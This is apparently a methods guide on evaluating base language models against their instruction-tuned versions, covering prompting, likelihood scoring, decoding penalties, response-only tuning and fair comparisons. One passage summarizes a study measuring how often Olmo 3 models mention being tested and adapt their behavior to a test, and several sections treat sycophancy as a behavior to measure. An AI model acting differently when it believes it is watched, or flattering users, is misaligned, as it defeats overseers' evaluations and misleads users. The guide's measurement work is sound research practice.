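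Adding examples to the instruction prompt lowered the Qwen models' scores. On maths problems in Chinese, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 68.4% to 6.4%. The examples in this prompt had no labels, so nothing marked where an answer ended. The model may have solved the problem and then written another one, whose numbers the scoring program picked up. This is a guess, but Luan and colleagues warn that unwanted extra questions cause trouble for programs that take the last number in the output.

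As a check on whether the examples only taught Llama-3.1-8B the expected format, GPT-4o judged the model's outputs against the correct answers, with no requirement on format. The table compares the two scoring methods.

| Benchmark | Instruction: program | Instruction: GPT-4o | Labels and examples: program | Labels and examples: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMath | 20.6 | 22.7 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
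| Gaokao2023EN | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| CollegeMath | 2.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 | 24.4 |

Lenient scoring recovered some lost answers, especially on CollegeMath, but most of the gap between the two prompts remained. So the model did give more correct answers after the labels and examples. It may have attempted more questions, or it may have solved more of those it attempted because the examples also showed worked reasoning. An evaluator could tell which by counting attempts separately.

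*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that a single solved problem in the prompt worked well for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But in Liu and colleagues' test, the same model scored much lower with four solved examples than with the question alone.

Models can also copy text from the examples into their answers. In the Turking Test, GPT-2 sometimes copied the worked example instead of dealing with the new text. Searching the outputs for names and numbers that occur only in the examples will catch the more obvious cases.

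Copied tone is harder to spot. Luan and colleagues point out that models imitate the style of the examples as well as their reasoning, which is useful in a maths test but a serious problem in a test of sycophancy. If the prompt contains three exchanges in which an assistant warmly agrees with the user, the model may agree with a fourth user only because it is continuing the pattern. Examples in which the assistant contradicts the user would lower the rate of agreement.

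The best examples for such a test are unrelated to the behavior being measured, such as short factual questions with one-sentence answers. Even these have a tone, and because they all contain answers, they make the model less likely to hedge. Repeating the test with examples in a different tone shows how much the result depends on the first set. If the sycophancy rate moves from 20% to 60%, the measured rate mostly reflects the examples.

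### Likelihood scoring

An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed candidate answers. The model writes nothing this way, so it can't echo, continue or hedge, and the answering rate no longer matters.

The usual version for multiple-choice tests lists the options with their letters, adds "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of the letters. Luan and colleagues propose a fill-in-the-blank version that leaves out the list. The program joins each option to the question and measures its perplexity, which is low when the text is easy to predict. For an option y with n tokens after a question x:

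perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/n)

The option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. The exponent corrects for length. For the capital of Australia, suppose "Sydney" is one token with a probability of 0.3, and "Canberra" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. "Sydney" has the higher total probability, since "Canberra" has only 0.18, but "Canberra" has the lower perplexity, at 2.4 compared with 3.3. Total probability favors short options, while perplexity favors long ones whose later tokens are easy to guess, so researchers should report which one they used.

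The fill-in-the-blank version is meant for small models and early stages of training, when a model may know a fact but not yet be able to connect it to an answer letter. Luan and colleagues tested this on checkpoints from two models they were training, with about 1 and 2 billion parameters. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how steadily the scores rose. It is 1 if each checkpoint scores higher than the one before, and around 0 if the order is random.

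| Benchmark | 1B, letters | 1B, fill-in | 2B, letters | 2B, fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CMMLU | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Scores rose more steadily than with letters in five of the six comparisons, so the method is useful for tracking a model through training, though a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. The larger model benefited less on all three benchmarks, and on CMMLU its scores rose slightly less steadily than with letters. More capable base models can usually handle letters, as Yao and colleagues found with a tight prompt. Leaving out the list of options also makes some questions meaningless, such as "Which of the following is true?"

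Likelihood scoring measures only which of the given answers a model gives the highest probability. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.002 and "Sydney" 0.001, and the remaining 0.997 goes to repeating the question and other text, it gets full marks, although it would almost never answer if it generated text freely. Guessing also earns 25% on a test with four options, but close to nothing on a free-form test. A likelihood score should therefore never be presented as comparable to a free-form score.

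The method can be extended to behavior, for example by comparing the probability of a sentence that agrees with the user with that of one that disagrees. But each sentence is only one of many ways to say the same thing. A model might be more likely to disagree overall and still give a particular sentence of disagreement a low probability because its wording is unusual. Using several wordings for each side reduces this problem.

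### Stop strings, penalties and resampling

For questions that need free-form answers, the evaluator can also change how the program generates text. The simplest way is to set a stop string, which ends the output as soon as the model writes it. Luan and colleagues used "Problem:", the label in front of every question in their prompt, so generation stopped when the model began to invent another problem. A stop string works well against stray text after an answer, but it doesn't help when the model never answers. If the output opens with "Problem:", the program returns an empty string, which the evaluator should count as a continuation.

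Repetition loops need a different remedy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH500 contained repetition at the end, compared with 20% for the 7B version and 2% for a tuned Llama model. A model can lose a point if it starts looping before it gives its final answer.

Most remedies for loops change the score, or logit, that a model computes for every possible next token. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so subtracting 1.5 makes it about 4.5 times less likely relative to the others. The common methods differ in what they penalize:

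- A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has already appeared.
- A frequency penalty subtracts more the more often the token has appeared.
- A repetition penalty scales down the score of every token that has appeared.
- No-repeat blocking forbids any sequence of a chosen length from occurring twice.

All of these also penalize harmless repetition. The answer to a maths problem has to reuse the numbers in the question, and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" must repeat "capital" and "France". *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tests a more selective method called DRY. It finds the longest recent stretch of text that has occurred before and penalizes only the token that would continue the copy. The penalty is λβⁿ⁻ᴸ, where n is the length of the match, L is the length of copy to allow freely, and λ and β set the strength. With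 L = 2, λ = 1 and β = 2, matches of 3, 4 and 5 tokens bring penalties of 2, 4 and 8. Line breaks, colons and other structural marks interrupt a match, so DRY doesn't penalize repeated labels and formatting.

The table shows how often a generated token extended an earlier run of at least four tokens, averaged over three small instruction-tuned models.

| Method | Tokens extending an earlier run |
|---|---|
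| None | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| No-repeat blocking | 4.3% |

No-repeat blocking was the most harmful method in a test on the 70B version of Llama 3, although it looks like the best choice here. It lowered the model's scores by more than ten percentage points on both a knowledge test and a set of school maths problems. The repetition penalty lowered the model's score on a test of conversation. DRY had no clear effect on any of the three tests. Weidmann and colleagues did not test base models, which may loop more and need stronger settings.

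Penalizing copying does not make a model answer the question. Suppose a model has started an echo and written "What is the capital of", and the next token, "France", has a probability of 95%. With the settings above, DRY cuts that to less than 1%. The model might then write "Spain?", which turns the echo into a new question. This lowers the echo rate without raising the answering rate, so an evaluator should judge such remedies by the number of attempts to answer.

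Resampling can help when a model answers only occasionally. Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one of eight sampled outputs was right, a measure called pass@8. With a suitable template, all six of their base models solved some questions this way. But a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly each time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. Pass@8 is therefore useful for checking whether a model can produce a right answer, which is what matters before reinforcement learning, but it is a poor measure of typical behavior. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, but it also led Pythia-12B to invent list items instead of repeating them.

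### Training on responses alone

If changing the prompt and decoding is not enough, a small amount of training usually is. The lightest version, response-only tuning, deletes the instructions from the tuning data, so the model learns what responses look like without learning which response belongs to which instruction.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2025) tune models on responses without instructions. In training, the model sees only the marker that opens the assistant's turn and then the response. An and colleagues add the instruction, with its own marker, when they test the model. They report that these models respond to a wide range of instructions much as ordinary instruction-tuned models do. Because the tuning includes no instructions, the ability to follow them must come from pretraining.

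Hewitt and colleagues found much the same, with a win rate of about 43% against ordinary instruction tuning. They also ruled out two simple explanations. The win rate was almost the same, 41.8%, when they replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers with the neutral names A and B, so the model was not relying on those words to infer its task. The result also did not depend on responses that restated the deleted instruction and so put it back into the training data. GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 such responses among the 1,030, and the win rate for OLMo-7B stayed at about 43%.

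The training responses do not even have to be the kind that the later instructions call for. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single narrow task, this time including the inputs, and then gave them general instructions. The table shows how often a judge preferred these models' responses to those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
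|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on school maths gave a sensible explanation of how US states got their names. Such models still often ended their answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions did. Models trained on chess were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game.

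After any training, an evaluator is no longer testing the base model. The model can also pick up the tone, length and habits of the responses it is tuned on. An and colleagues found that models could learn to refuse unsafe requests from tuning on responses alone, so a few refusals in the response set could change the refusal rate that a safety test is supposed to measure. Response-only tuning is a fair way to learn what a base model could do with a little help, but a poor way to measure its refusals or sycophancy.

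### Three rules written by hand

Hewitt and colleagues' three rules leave the parameters alone and adjust the scores of tokens as the model writes. If r(w, x) is the total adjustment for token w after text x, then:

new probability of w ∝ (base model's probability of w) × e^r(w, x)

The rules and their weights are short enough to list in full:

| Rule | Adjustment | Effect relative to unadjusted tokens |
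|---|---|---|
| Favor stopping | +0.06 for each token written so far | 20 times as likely after 50 tokens, 400 times after 100 |
| Lower 8 tokens, including "I", "We", "What", "should" and the symbols in the role markers | −3 to −6 | 20 to 400 times less likely |
| Raise 7 tokens, such as line breaks, list symbols and the exclamation mark | +1 | 2.7 times as likely |
| Penalize tokens already used | −1.5 | 4.5 times less likely |

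The second and third rows together form the rule that shifts 15 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues describe the last rule as covering words used in the response so far, but in their published code it also covers the words of the instruction, so it directly penalizes echoes.

Suppose that after the question about France, a base model gives "What" a probability of 0.30, "I" 0.25, "The" 0.15 and "Paris" 0.10, with the remaining 0.20 spread thinly over other tokens. Greedy decoding picks "What", and the model probably goes on to repeat the question or ask another. The rules subtract 3 points from "What" because it is a listed token and 1.5 because it appears in the question, and they subtract 5 from "I". After rescaling, "The" has a probability of 0.33, "Paris" 0.22, and "What" and "I" less than 0.01 each. The model now starts an answer, although the rules contain no information about France.

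All three rules contributed to the rise in Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing the rule on stopping lowered the win rate most, but it also fell to 14.3% without the penalty on used tokens and to 16.3% without the 15 shifted tokens. Most of the gain remained even when the model was free to write "I" and repeat the role markers, so mistaken refusals and copied markers can't have been the only obstacles. Hewitt and colleagues say in a blog post on the work that base models also often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

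These rules are more useful as an experiment than for evaluation. Making "I" about 150 times less likely suppresses "I'm not sure" whether or not the model has an answer, and it also suppresses "I agree", so it would invalidate any measurement of hedging or sycophancy.

### How thin is the barrier to answering?

All this suggests that a base model differs little from one that answers. A different template took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 0% to 38%, and about twenty lines of code raised Llama-2-7B's win rate tenfold. Hewitt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 78% of the tokens in a tuned model's responses were the base model's most probable choice, and about 92% were among its top three.

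But the remaining tokens could be the ones that matter, such as the first few, which determine whether the output becomes an answer. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to say which of the other moves to change.

A small change can get a base model to answer without making it answer well. Hewitt and colleagues treat win rates above about 10% as typical of models that give reasonable responses, so the 24.4% win rate shows that the rules changed the model's behavior. But the judge still preferred the tuned version about three times out of four, even though that version had learned from only 1,030 examples. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample outputs and call all of them coherent but only one really good. They chose the rules and weights by hand for Llama-2-7B, checking them on 56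 instructions, so another model might need different ones.

A low answering rate is weak evidence about a base model's ability, so an evaluator should try at least a second template and a few solved examples before concluding that the model can't do something. A high answering rate after enough adjustments is equally weak evidence about how the model tends to behave without them.

### Choosing a method

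| Situation | What to try | What the result then measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not been tested before | Two or three plain templates on spare questions, choosing by answering rate | Behavior under that template |
| It repeats or extends the question | Labels, a few solved examples and a matching stop string | Behavior after those examples |
| The question has a short list of possible answers | Likelihood scoring, with the fill-in-the-blank version for small or early models | Preference among the given answers |
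| It answers and then adds stray text | A stop string | The same answer, cut to length |
| It starts to answer and then loops | DRY, with a check that correct answers survive | Ability with loops partly suppressed |
| It answers only now and then | Several samples for each question | Whether a right answer is within reach |
| The test is about hedging, refusal or sycophancy | Plain labels and unrelated examples, repeated with a second set, without penalties on particular words | Behavior in those settings, with a rough idea of how much it varies |
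| Nothing in the prompt works, and the test is about ability | Response-only tuning | Ability of a new, lightly tuned model |

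## Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Researchers who claim that tuning created, removed or strengthened a behavior usually compare a tuned model with its base version. Echoes and hedges can mislead them because they mostly affect the base model. Suppose an evaluator gives both models 200 prompts and counts the outputs that show some behavior, such as sycophancy:

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
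| Prompts answered | 80 | 190 |
| Answers that show the behavior | 40 | 57 |
| Rate over all outputs | 20% | 28.5% |
| Rate over answers only | 50% | 30% |

Tuning seems to have strengthened the behavior if the evaluator divides by all outputs, and weakened it if the evaluator divides only by the outputs that are answers. The result also depends on whether researchers give both models the same bare prompt, give both the same few-shot prompt, or give each model the prompt that suits it best.

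### The same bare prompt

A comparison using a bare prompt estimates how differently the two models continue the same text, including whether they answer at all. This is useful to someone who plans to run both models on such text. But if the base model mostly echoes or continues the prompt instead of answering, a behavior that is equally common in both models' answers will look like a product of tuning. Hedges can have the opposite effect when the behavior being measured is caution. A base model that copies "I don't know" from its prompt will look cautious, and tuning will seem to have removed that caution.

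In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 models mention being tested at different stages of training. They sampled three outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, and a judge model scored each output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behavior to the test). For the 7B model, 0.5% of the base version's outputs scored above 0, compared with 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning. For the 32B model, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.4%.

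An output that never answers the prompt would normally score 0, just like an answer that doesn't mention a test. If the tuned 7B model answered every prompt and the base model answered only 13% of them, the rate of nonzero scores among answers would be the same for both. For the 32B model, the rates would match if the base version answered 27%. The increase after tuning came entirely from outputs with a score of 1, which means weak or ambiguous signs. Scores of 2 or 3 were more common in the base models than at any later stage, though they made up only about 10 of 3,000 outputs for the 7B model and 16 for the 32B model. The results are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning made the models more likely to say they are being tested.

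A bare prompt can also put the tuned model at a disadvantage. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of a text to continue. The base models did so, but the tuned models tended to answer questions in the text, summarize it or rate it, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. Without that instruction, the tuned models would have looked much worse at imitating style than they were.

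Non-answers also matter when researchers measure how much of a tuned model's advantage they can reproduce in its base version. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered base models towards particular reasoning steps at moments chosen with the help of a reasoning model. This closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

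The steered and unsteered base models received identical prompts, so differences in prompting can't explain the gain from steering. But suppose a base model scores 30%, the reasoning model scores 80%, and 30 of the 50 points between them come from outputs that never reach an answer. Steering that only got the base model to finish its answers could recover 60% of the gap. Counting the outputs that reach an answer with and without steering would show how much of the recovery came from finishing more answers.

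### Each model's own best prompt

Giving each model its best prompt removes many echoes and shows how the two models compare when each is used well, which is often the most useful comparison for a test of ability. However, the difference between the models then reflects their prompts as well as their training. When prompts introduced an assistant, Kissane and colleagues' base models refused 48% of harmful requests, so a base model's best prompt may cause some of its hedges.

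Trying more templates on one model than on the other can also bias the comparison. If ten templates are equally good but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. An evaluator who tries ten templates on the base model but only the official chat template on the tuned one gives the base model this advantage. Choosing the template on separate prompts from those used for the final scores avoids this bias.

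For a behavior such as sycophancy, evaluators should choose the prompt with the highest answering rate. If they choose the one that produces the least sycophancy, the comparison mostly reflects how hard they searched for that prompt.

### One shared few-shot prompt

When both models get the same few-shot prompt and the same decoding settings, any systematic difference in their outputs must come from the models. The examples also show the base model where an answer belongs, so it echoes less. This is usually the best of the three designs for estimating how training changed the content of answers.

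However, the examples can hide part of what training changed. Confident examples may stop both models from hedging, even if the tuned model has learned to admit ignorance. An example of declining to answer may affect the base model more than the tuned one. In either case, the result holds only for that set of examples.

A few-shot prompt in plain text lacks the chat markers that the tuned model learned to respond to. If tuning changed a behavior only in chats, comparing the two models on such a prompt could miss it. So a small difference doesn't show that users of the tuned model would see little change.

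### A 33-point lead for base models

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report that base models scored far higher than their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest gap was 32.67 percentage points, for Llama3-70B with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives results in percent for five of their eight model pairs. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 20 outputs is right.

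| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The base models and their tuned versions produced their 20 outputs in different ways. The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues greedily from each. Because each output starts with a different token, this method is also a good remedy for echoes. If the most probable first token starts a copy of the question, the model still has 19 other ways to begin.

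The tuned models instead produced 20 random samples at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the program picks the second only about 0.03% of the time. The samples can differ where two tokens are almost equally likely, but many of the 20 outputs will be nearly the same.

The base models therefore had many more real chances. As with pass@8, a score based on the best of several outputs can be far above typical performance, so the base Llama3-70B's score of 90.8% doesn't mean it usually solves these problems.

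The prompts differed too. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed outputs. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the first answer from each output.

Something other than reasoning ability probably lowered the tuned models' scores. Without examples, the tuned version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 17 points below the tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B. The tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 67% and 70% without examples, despite their very different sizes, and between 95% and 98% with eight examples. The JSON format is a plausible cause, but only the raw outputs could confirm it.

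The comparison with eight examples is more informative because both models were given solved problems, though the decoding still differed. The tuned model scored higher than the base model in four of the eight pairs and lower in the other four. The differences ranged from 3.9 points in favor of the base model to 7.4 points in favor of the tuned one.

The scoring program also affected some of the gaps. On the harder MATH500 problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under one program, but only 0.8 points higher under another.

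On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base models outscored their tuned versions in six of eight pairs when given no examples. However, the two largest leads were for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, whose base versions have identical scores in six of the seven categories. Such a match is very unlikely between two different models, so the table probably contains a copying error.

Munjal and colleagues leave testing tuned models with the same sampling to future work. Their results suggest that large base models can often reach the right answer within 20 varied attempts, but don't show that instruction tuning makes models worse at maths. A much fairer test would give the tuned models the same 20 first-token branches and let them answer in free form.

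### Separating the prompt from the training

Huang and colleagues, whose study found many more confident errors in tuned models than in base models, tried to separate the effect of training from that of the chat template. They used three kinds of prompt:

- The base models received an instruction to answer with only the entity's name, two solved examples, and the question between "Q:" and "A:".
- The tuned models received the same instruction and the question in their chat template, without examples.
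- In a further test, the tuned models received only the question between "Q:" and "A:".

The table gives the number of confident errors on 22,267 questions.

| Model | Base, instruction and examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper describes the last prompt as identical to the one for the base models, but the templates in its appendix show that the last prompt lacks the instruction and both examples. The difference between 18 and 108 errors for LLaMA-3-8B therefore still reflects a change of prompt as well as a change of training. The direction of the bias is unclear, because examples could make a model more confident by showing it the expected format, or less confident by keeping its answers short, since this measure favors long answers.

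The prompt seems to matter at least as much as training in two of the three pairs, which casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' conclusion that training accounts for most of the increase in confident errors. For LLaMA-3-8B, the chat template produced 619 more confident errors than the base model made, and 529 of those (85%) disappeared when the researchers switched to plain labels. The corresponding shares were 49% for Mistral-7B and 66% for Qwen3-8B. The tuned models still made several times as many confident errors as the base models, so training may well have a large effect too.

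Echoes are unlikely to explain the tuned models' errors. Two people checked 500 confident errors and classed 493 as real factual mistakes. The researchers did not test the tuned models with the base models' exact prompt, or the base models with plain labels. Testing every model on every prompt would show how much training and the prompt each contribute, and whether the effect of training depends on the prompt.

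The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, tuning multiplies confident errors by 35 in the main results but only by 10 in the prompt experiment. For Mistral-7B, the base model is more accurate than the tuned one in the main results (52.3% versus 41.6%), but the results for the two separate question sets imply that it is less accurate (35.8% versus 47.6%).

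Comparing training stages gives better evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning. Wrong answers averaged between 2.6 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so length explains little of the increase. The last three models had all learned to answer, so echoes are less likely to distort the rise from 258 to 852 than any comparison with the base model.

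### Instruction data in base models

Even a well-matched comparison may not show the full effect of instruction training, because some base models have already been trained on instructions. Developers often end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected data, known as midtraining. For the Olmo 3 models, this data included instructions with responses and written-out reasoning, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). In a test that kept the total amount of text the same, adding this material raised the average base-model score from 48.8 to 50.7, and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7.

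The Olmo 3 team also tested how to format the instructions. When the chat markers were special tokens, the model wrote them in its outputs, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43% to 0. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02%. The team attributes the fall mainly to disrupted answer parsing, so the 0 is a poor measure of the model's maths ability. They removed the template and separated the parts with line breaks instead.

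Other developers treat chat markers differently, which affects the prompt an evaluator should try first. In the models described in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the markers keep their random initial values until midtraining, when the developers start using them to format conversations. A chat template may work well on a checkpoint from after midtraining, but there is no reason to expect that from an earlier one.

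*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes a base model, Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, in which the vectors for two chat markers are exactly zero. With the chat template, the model still answered maths questions but did much worse on tests of code, science and instruction following. The researchers therefore used plain prompts for their main results and reported results for both settings. The model is a diffusion model, which doesn't simply write one token after another, but untrained markers are a problem for any base model.

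The evidence on Qwen models is mixed. The answering rates reported by Liu and colleagues suggest the Qwen2.5 models were trained on many questions paired with answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that contamination in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models has confounded many studies of reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores can rise when a model is trained with random rewards, which shouldn't happen unless its earlier training data included something close to the test.

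But Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found signs that Qwen3-8B-Base may have seen little instruction data. On maths problems, outputs that the model considered more probable were more often correct. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, such as formatting requests, the more probable outputs were less often correct. The researchers also suggest that the model may instead have trouble telling likely text that follows the instruction from likely text that doesn't. Either way, a Qwen base model that answers a bare maths question may still ignore a request for a particular format.

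The name "base" does not reliably indicate how a model will respond to a bare question. Qwen2.5 models are likely to answer a maths question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base is less likely to. For Olmo 3, a question followed by a line break is a sensible first prompt to try, since this format resembles the instruction data in its midtraining. A short test of how often a model answers is more reliable than these expectations.

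### Choosing a clean baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim. To find out what a developer's tuning did to a released base model, an evaluator should compare the tuned version with that base model, whatever its pretraining contained. To find out whether instruction data creates a behavior at all, the evaluator needs a checkpoint from before the model saw such data. If a released base model already learned the behavior from instruction data in midtraining, it will differ little from the tuned version, and instruction data will wrongly appear to have had no effect.

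Milička and colleagues consider OpenAI's davinci-002 a relatively clean baseline because later base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on the outputs of other language models. Pythia is another option for the same reason. Both models are old, though, so differences between either one and a current assistant could come from many changes besides tuning.

The Olmo 3 family includes a more recent baseline for its tuned versions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists public checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3's training. The last is step 1,413,814 for the 7B model and step 656,000 for the 32B model. These checkpoints may have learned from chatbot text on the web, but they predate the instruction data that the developers added in midtraining.

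An evaluator could run the same prompts on the last checkpoint from the first training stage, the released base model and each tuned version. If the answering rate rises sharply before instruction tuning begins, some of the change happened in midtraining. Midtraining adds maths and code as well as instructions, so this comparison alone wouldn't prove that the instructions caused the rise.

### Prompts that both models answer

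The comparison in the 200-prompt example is fairer if it includes only the prompts that both models answered. The table divides the prompts by which model answered them.

| Answered by | Prompts | Base shows the behavior | Tuned shows the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 76 | 38 | 19 |
| Only the base model | 4 | 2 | – |
| Only the tuned model | 114 | – | 38 |
| Neither | 6 | – | – |

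On the 76 prompts that both models answered, the base model shows the behavior in 50% of its answers and the tuned model in 25%. Because both models answered the same prompts, echoes and differences in prompt difficulty or subject can't explain this gap.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The totals don't show how often both models displayed the behavior on the same prompt. The evidence for a difference is weakest if they never did, meaning one model displayed it on 38 prompts and the other on 19 different ones. Even then, if each of those 57 prompts were equally likely to elicit the behavior from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence is stronger the more prompts the two models have in common, so evaluators should publish the results for each prompt.

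The 76 prompts that both models answered may not represent the other 124. The tuned model showed the behavior on 25% of these shared prompts and 33% of the prompts that only it answered, so the two groups may differ. Perhaps the base model tends to answer short factual questions and continue the text of long personal ones, where sycophancy is more common. If the base model had answered all 200 prompts, its rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 80%. The tuned model's range is only 28.5% to 33.5%, so either model could have the higher rate over all 200 prompts.

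The comparison also doesn't show why the rates differ. If the two models received different prompts, the prompts may be responsible. If they received the same prompt, the tuned model's additional training is the more likely cause, but the result doesn't identify which stage of training or kind of data was responsible.

A better template or several samples per prompt would give the evaluator more shared prompts. If the base model's rate stays about 25 points higher as the number of shared prompts grows from 76 to 150, the original result probably didn't depend on which prompts the base model happened to answer, but if the gap shrinks or reverses, it probably did.

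### What to report

Readers can check a comparison for these problems only if the report gives enough detail. It should include:

- The exact version of each model and the full prompt it received, with every example, label and line break.
- The decoding settings for each model: the method, temperature, number of samples, length limit, stop strings and any penalties.
- The answering rate of each model, and how the evaluator decided what counted as an answer.
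- The number of outputs in each category.
- The rate of the behavior over all outputs and over answers only, with the counts behind both.
- A random sample of raw outputs from each model, including the ones that aren't answers.

For the 200-prompt example, the counts by category might look like this:

| Category | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with or without a hedge | 80 | 190 |
| Full or partial echo | 30 | 0 |
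| Continuation | 52 | 1 |
| Hedge without an answer | 14 | 4 |
| Refusal | 4 | 5 |
| Repetition loop | 12 | 0 |
| Unrelated or empty | 8 | 0 |

These counts show that continuations and echoes make up 82 of the base model's 120 non-answers, so labels and a few solved examples would be a good next step. Twenty randomly chosen outputs per model would also let readers judge whether the evaluator sorted them sensibly. Hand-picked samples can't do this because they may show only the clearest cases.
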